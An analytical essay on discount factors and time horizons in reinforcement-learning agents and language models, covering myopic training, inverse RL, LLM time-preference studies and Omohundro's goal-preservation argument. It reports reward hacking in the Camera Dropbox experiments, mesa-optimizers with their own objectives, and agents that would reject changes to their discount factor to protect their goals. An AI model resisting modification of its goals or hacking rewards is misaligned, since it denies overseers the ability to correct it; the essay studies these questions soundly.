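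The discount factor in the training algorithm governs how the weights change, but it doesn't directly set how far ahead the learned procedure is useful. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this by retraining a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of actions from a record of past actions and results. They used rows of three slot machines and Frozen Lake, a grid world where the agent has to find a goal without falling into holes. Each task repeated for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it. The agents received no bonus for exploring.

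On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the scores depended strongly on how often a task repeated.

| Average episodes per task | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Memory mattered as well. Cutting it from 1,024 tokens to 32 reduced the slot-machine score to −0.052.

These agents trained with a discount of 0.9 between episodes, so training rewarded them for finding a good machine early. Rentschler and Roberts then set that discount to 0, which removed any reward for information that would pay off only in later episodes. They expected exploration to disappear. It continued on the slot machines, where they report no appreciable loss of performance but give no score. The agents' choices varied at first and became more consistent as results came in. In Frozen Lake,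 the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which is still well above random play.

Their explanation is based on *Thompson sampling*, a standard method that makes a random guess at each machine's payout, consistent with the evidence so far, and plays the machine with the highest guess. Guesses about unfamiliar machines vary more, so the method sometimes plays those machines. A network trained to predict average rewards shouldn't behave this way. Rentschler and Roberts hypothesize that the model's estimates vary with the details of its record in a way that resembles random guesses. They suggest that this works less well in Frozen Lake because values over many steps are harder to estimate.

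Some of the result could have a simpler explanation. Suppose payout rates are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An untried machine then has an expected payout of 1/2, and a machine that has failed once has an expected payout of 1/3. An agent that maximizes only the next expected reward should therefore switch to an untried machine after a failure, which also gathers information that helps later without sacrificing immediate reward. This mechanism would help less in a grid world, where searching for a better route often means giving up a known one.

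### What a training discount guarantees

With γ = 0, a standard policy-gradient update gives an action no credit for rewards from later steps. This limits what training encourages, and the MONA experiments show that it can change behaviour completely. But the limit applies only to individual updates, and only if the immediate reward doesn't already reflect later results. It doesn't constrain an outer loop that selects agents by other means, and it doesn't stop training from reinforcing far-sighted behaviour that earns immediate reward.

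A short training horizon also doesn't, by itself, remove a long horizon that the agent already has. In one Camera Dropbox experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always hacked. MONA removed the hacking in about as many training steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch, but this was probably due mostly to the approval. Without approval, a move towards blocking the camera gets the same 0.01 penalty as any other move, so one-step training would do little to discourage it.

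This matters most for language models because, before any reinforcement learning, they learn from text written by people who plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. They warn that a model with a learned "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

Researchers therefore have to measure the agent's own horizon from its behaviour. The slot-machine agents would be good subjects, because a researcher could also give them the number of plays left on each row and see whether they stop trying unfamiliar machines on the last play, when information has no further use. An agent that explores to gain later reward should then give up any exploration that lowers its immediate reward, while one that explores by accident would have no reason to change.

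## Do trained agents treat their horizon as a goal or a tool?

Even a good measurement of how far ahead an agent looks would not show what the agent would do if it could change that distance.

### A test for the two readings

An agent treats its horizon as a *tool* if it would change the horizon whenever doing so served some other standard. It treats its horizon as a *goal* if it judges even changes to the horizon by its current horizon. An agent judges a change by a discount factor when it uses that discount factor to calculate the return with and without the change, and prefers the option with the larger return.

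In the A/B example, action A gives a reward of 1 now and action B gives a reward of 2 after three steps. Two agents that act on γ = 0.7 both take A, and they behave identically until someone offers to raise their discount factor to 0.99, which would make them take B. The first agent evaluates the offer using 0.7, so it values keeping its discount factor at 1 and changing it at 0.69, and it rejects the offer. The second evaluates the offer using 0.99, so it values the same options at 1 and 1.94, and it accepts.

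An agent that refuses a change to its discount factor may still treat its horizon as a tool. Petrik and Scherrer's Tetris program cleared about five times as many lines with a training discount around 0.86 as with 1, so an agent that used the lower value purely to clear lines would refuse to raise it to 1. The offered change therefore has to serve the further standard, and it has to alter what the agent does. An agent that went from 0.7 to 0.75 would still choose A, so it would lose nothing by any standard.

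The standard an agent uses to judge its discount factor may have a horizon of its own. An agent that gives up a discount factor of 0.7 because it judges results at 0.99 treats 0.7 as a tool, but 0.99 is then part of its goal, unless it would give that up for something else too. Any standard that adds up reward over time has to weight delays somehow, even if equally, though a standard such as winning the match does not. The same agent can therefore hold one horizon as a goal and use another as a tool. For example, in the random environments of Jiang and colleagues, an agent that wanted the highest return at 0.99 but had little data should have planned with a discount factor of about 0.5.

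### The argument from practice

The way designers handle γ suggests a short argument about the agents they train:

1. Designers treat γ as a means, and change it when another value works better.
2. Training passes the designers' attitude on to the agent.
3. So trained agents treat their horizons as means.

The first premise is mostly true, because designers usually choose γ to improve some other result. Petrik and Scherrer lowered it to clear more lines in Tetris, OpenAI raised it to win more Dota 2 matches, and Xu and colleagues wrote a program that adjusted it to raise game scores. There are exceptions. When a company discounts income at the interest rate it pays, for example, γ is part of what the owner wants.

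The second premise is much weaker. Suppose two designers run the same program with γ = 0.99 and the same random seed. One chose 0.99 because learning was unstable at higher values. The other believes that reward loses one percent of its worth with each step of delay. The two runs produce agents with identical weights, because the reason for choosing γ never enters the calculation. An agent may still end up treating its horizon as a tool, but it can't have acquired that attitude from the designer through γ.

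Language models are a partial exception, because their training text includes papers in which people explain why they changed γ. A model could learn from these papers to treat its horizon as a tool. But the same text contains many arguments that patience, or living for the moment, is worthwhile in itself.

### When the designer's means becomes the agent's end

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separate the designer's goal from the agent's. Each goal consists of a reward function and a rule for adding up reward over time. Most designers give the agent their own reward function, and Sorg and colleagues ask when a different one would work better.

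In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors, and the designer counted the worms it ate. The bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see a worm only when it stood on the same square. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mix of two rewards, one for eating and one for actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place.

| Bird | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per 1,000 steps |
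|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Has the designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Has the best mix found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked | – | – | 115.3 |

The bird rewarded only for worms did far worse than one that moved at random. The bird with the best mix of rewards for worms and novelty found about 65% as many worms as one with a memory and a better model. The designers rewarded novelty only because it led to worms, but nothing in the bird's planner records this. The planner maximises the sum of the two rewards, so the bird treats novelty as an end in itself.

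A companion experiment let the bird see the worms but limited how many steps it could plan ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as planning two steps deeper. At a depth of eight the bird could find any worm by planning, and the extra reward no longer helped. A low discount factor in training also stops helping once there is enough data. A designer would remove either aid once it stopped helping, but an agent that had it as a goal would keep it.

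These experiments varied the reward and the planning depth, not γ. The birds planned with γ = 0.99, but the designers scored them by average reward. Nobody measured the effect of this difference.

### Training pressure and learned objectives

The bird's planner calculates with a reward function every time it acts, but many trained networks don't. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target. In policy-gradient training, reward changes the network's weights to make the actions that led to it more likely. A network can learn those actions without representing reward or having it as a goal.

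The same reasoning applies to γ, which sets how strongly a later reward reinforces an earlier action but need not be represented in the network. *Two notions of a goal* adds that an agent whose training has stopped acts without learning, while one that keeps learning does both at once. In an agent that keeps learning, γ would continue to shape the policy, but the policy still might not take γ into account.

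In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another possibility. Training may produce a network that searches for actions that score well by some objective, and this learned objective can differ from the one in the training algorithm. It could include a horizon. In the A/B example, every discount factor above 0.794 leads to the same choice, so training at 0.99 could produce a network that uses 0.85 in its search. If that network also used 0.85 to evaluate changes to itself, its horizon would be a goal, even though its designer used γ as a tool and did not choose 0.85.

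So the argument from practice fails, though its conclusion may still be true of some agents, depending on how they compute their actions.

### Where the discount is when the agent acts

Some agents use an explicit γ whenever they act. The simulated bird does this, as does the robot-control planner in *HaM-World*, which scores imagined sequences of actions at 0.99. If such a planner could also change γ, and its model predicted how the change would alter its later choices, it would compare the outcomes using its current γ. In the A/B example, a planner with γ = 0.7 would therefore reject a change to 0.99. It would be treating its horizon as a goal, as a direct result of how it calculates. But ordinary planners can't choose to change γ. The bird could move and eat, and its model covered worms and corridors but not its own settings.

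*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that a designer can either send the agent rewards and discounts separately or send rewards that are already discounted. In the A/B example, the designer could give a reward of 1 for A and 0.686 for B, and have the agent add up its rewards without discounting them. The agent would take A, as it would at γ = 0.7, but there would be no discount factor for anyone to offer to change.

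Other networks receive γ as an input, like those in Xu and colleagues' Atari agents, or have a switchable horizon, like Agent57's. The code around such a network sets the horizon, so neither "goal" nor "tool" describes how the network alone treats it.

Most policies contain no γ. This is true of nearly every agent trained with PPO, and of language models after training. For these, a horizon could be a goal or a tool only if the network represents its own future choices and can influence them. A network that balances a pole on a cart presumably does neither, but a language model that edits its own instructions, leaves notes for later sessions or helps to train its successor might do both.

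### Why choices may not reveal the discount

Watching an agent is a poor way to find out which discount factor it uses, let alone whether it treats its horizon as a goal or a tool. Any policy is optimal at every discount factor from 0 to 1 if the agent receives a reward of -1 whenever it departs from that policy and 0 otherwise. An observer who doesn't know the agent's reward function can therefore fit any discount factor to any behaviour.

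*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually with an assumed value for γ. Assuming γ is risky because many reward functions that explain the same behaviour at one discount factor imply different behaviour at another. Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 1 or right for nothing, and either way the next step ends the episode. A second reward function adds 1,980 to the reward for going right and subtracts 2,000 from the reward for the step that follows. At γ = 0.99 the two changes cancel, because 0.99 × 2,000 = 1,980, and left is still better by 1. At γ = 0.989 they add 2 to the return for going right, so right is better.

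This trick is *potential shaping*. It adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ gives every state an arbitrary number (here 2,000 for the state on the right and 0 for the others). At the discount factor in the formula, the additions cancel along any path, apart from a constant that depends only on where the agent starts. At any other discount factor they leave a remainder, which is proportional to the difference between the two discount factors and to Φ. Since Φ can be as large as one likes, even a tiny difference can matter.

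Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the observer assumes even a slightly wrong γ, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, and at that distance the two are almost unrelated. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains an earlier version of the result, which shows that the inference can fail but not by how much.

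*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, even with unlimited data, a reward function inferred under one discounting rule is generally too ambiguous to give the right policy under another. This holds in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, provided the two rules give different weights to the next step.

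These worst-case theorems prove that a misleading reward function exists, but not that a sensible method would choose it, and few people would seriously propose the values 1,980 and 2,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't ruled out too. The theorems are also about recovering rewards, not γ itself.

The discount factor is easier to find if a researcher controls the rewards and has good reason to think that the agent wants them. In the A/B example, the researcher could vary B's reward until the agent switches. An agent with γ = 0.9 switches when B's reward is about 1.37, and one with γ = 0.99 switches when it is about 1.03. But this only reveals the discount factor the agent acts on. Two agents that act on 0.7 switch at the same point even if one of them would willingly replace its 0.7 with 0.99.

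### Time preferences in language models

Researchers have run this kind of test on language models, mostly with imaginary money. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. It asked each model every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. The interest rates that best matched the answers ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

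The answers were fairly consistent, and newer models tended to be more consistent. In a test of six models, giving the user one of 36 names made almost no difference, while the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the interest rates.

These rates probably don't come from a training discount. For a language model, γ applies per token, not per month, and most developers set it to 1. A preference for $100 now over $103 next year more likely comes from text by people who can earn interest on savings, or from training to give sensible advice.

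*EconEvals* also told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%. Their choices matched that rate 94% to 100% of the time. GPT-5, for example, acts on a rate of about 4.9% by default, but on 1% or 20% when told to. The models seem to use the horizon as a tool for whatever the user wants. This is weak evidence, though, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and even an employee with strong views about saving would use a client's rate when asked.

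Prompts can also shift the preference less directly. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared answers to future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when the prompt stressed the future, but adapted only partly to who the user was or where they lived.

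*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined the shape of models' discounting by having them choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 some number of months later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as human answers often do, and larger models fit the curve better. The paper concludes that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but this doesn't follow, because a hyperbolic curve can be very steep. At a discount rate of k = 10 per month, a payment one month away would lose 91% of its value.

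### How stable the preferences are

The results for smaller models are less clear. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists use to measure k, with delays in days. Qwen3-4B's k was 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment 100 days away keeps 80% of its value for the model and 43% for a person.

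The researchers then varied the later payment until the model changed its answer. The same model's median k was now 0.018, which makes it slightly less patient than people. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. It once chose $31 today over $620 in a week, mentioning inflation. Playing a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but not over $925, and gave nearly the same reasons both times. It's hard to see any horizon in these answers, whether as a goal or a tool.

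*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show the regular pattern that discounting predicts. The examples it gives, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, are much smaller than the models in *EconEvals*, which may explain why the two papers disagree.

A larger test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues bears more directly on whether agents treat their horizon as a goal or a tool. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave no deadline. Others gave a time when the result would count, and if that was one to five years away, only the smaller payment would arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the larger payment.

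| Model | No deadline | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 96% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 1% | 100% | 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 preferred to wait ten years for money when the prompt gave no reason not to, but almost never did so when the money would come too late for its purpose. They adjusted their horizons to the purpose in the prompt, as expected if the horizon is a tool. Qwen3-4B usually chose the later money even when it would arrive eight years too late. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it 50% of the time because its answer depended on the order of the options. With a two-year deadline, reversing the order changed its answer every time.

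Rios-Sialer and colleagues judge the Claude models less favourably, and say they apply a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early payment". But the late payment always came at ten years, so a model that correctly worked out what would arrive in time would give the same answers. Better evidence for a crude rule is that some smaller Claude models began to favour options by their position when the deadline was 20 or 50 years. Varying the date of the late payment would show whether the models follow a fixed ten-year rule or work out what will arrive in time.

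Researchers also found that the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represented deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries. Adding a fixed pattern to that activity at one layer raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times. So a network with no γ can contain something like a horizon, which a researcher can shift by changing the network's activity. This horizon was easiest to read at layer 26 and easiest to shift at layers 19 to 22.

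Most of these studies use isolated questions, so they would miss a model that agrees to wait and later stops waiting. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) tests for this by having models decide minute by minute whether to keep waiting.

None of the tests described here let a model choose the horizon for its own later decisions. A researcher could ask a model to write the instructions for a later session in which it will make a series of A/B choices, and vary whether a longer horizon would help with its assigned task. A model that treats its horizon as a tool would lengthen it only when that helps, whereas one that treats it as a goal would write its usual interest rate into the instructions either way.

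### Would an agent protect its discount?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent will usually try to keep its goals from changing. The agent judges any change by its present goals, which it would be less likely to achieve if its future self pursued different ones. The agent at γ = 0.7 that rejects a change to 0.99 is a small example.

The argument applies only to an agent that represents its own future choices, can affect them, and judges the result by its present discount. A planner with an explicit γ would qualify if its designers let it change its own settings. So would a network that had learned to search with a horizon of its own, or a language model that had come to do the same by reasoning. The argument gives no reason to expect resistance to a new discount from a network that merely receives γ as an input, or from a policy that has learned a habit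 for each situation. An agent that used its horizon as a tool would protect the standard the horizon served, and would give up the horizon when that helped meet the standard.

Even where the argument applies, an agent with a short horizon has little reason to resist a change to its discount. Suppose the A/B choice comes 20 steps from now and somebody offers to change the discount just before it. An agent at 0.7 that was changed to 0.99 would lose 0.31 at the time of the choice, but only 0.31 × 0.7²⁰, or about 0.00025, discounted to the present, so it would accept the change in exchange for almost any immediate reward. An agent at 0.99 that was changed to 0.7 would lose 0.94 at the time of the choice, or about 0.77 discounted to the present. An agent with γ = 0 wouldn't give up any reward to prevent a change that took effect at the next step, so if somebody did train an agent with a truly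 myopic goal, it would have no reason to keep itself myopic.

Omohundro also assumes that the agent will rank plans the same way later as it does now. Skalse and Abate point out that only exponential discounting guarantees this. In their example, an agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at any point for a reward of 0. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

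Skalse and Abate describe three ways to handle this. A *resolute* agent, much like the one Moghimi and colleagues built, sticks to its first plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

The sophisticated agent gets 0, but by its present horizon it would get 1 if it could make its later self exercise. Raising the weight its later self puts on the next step from 0.5 to 0.54 would be enough. The agent should therefore accept this small change to its future discounting, because the change is worthwhile by its present horizon. An observer who saw it accept might wrongly conclude that it treats its horizon as a tool. To test whether it does, the observer would have to offer a change that takes effect immediately. The same precaution would apply to GPT-4o if its hyperbolic answers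 about money reflected how it acts.
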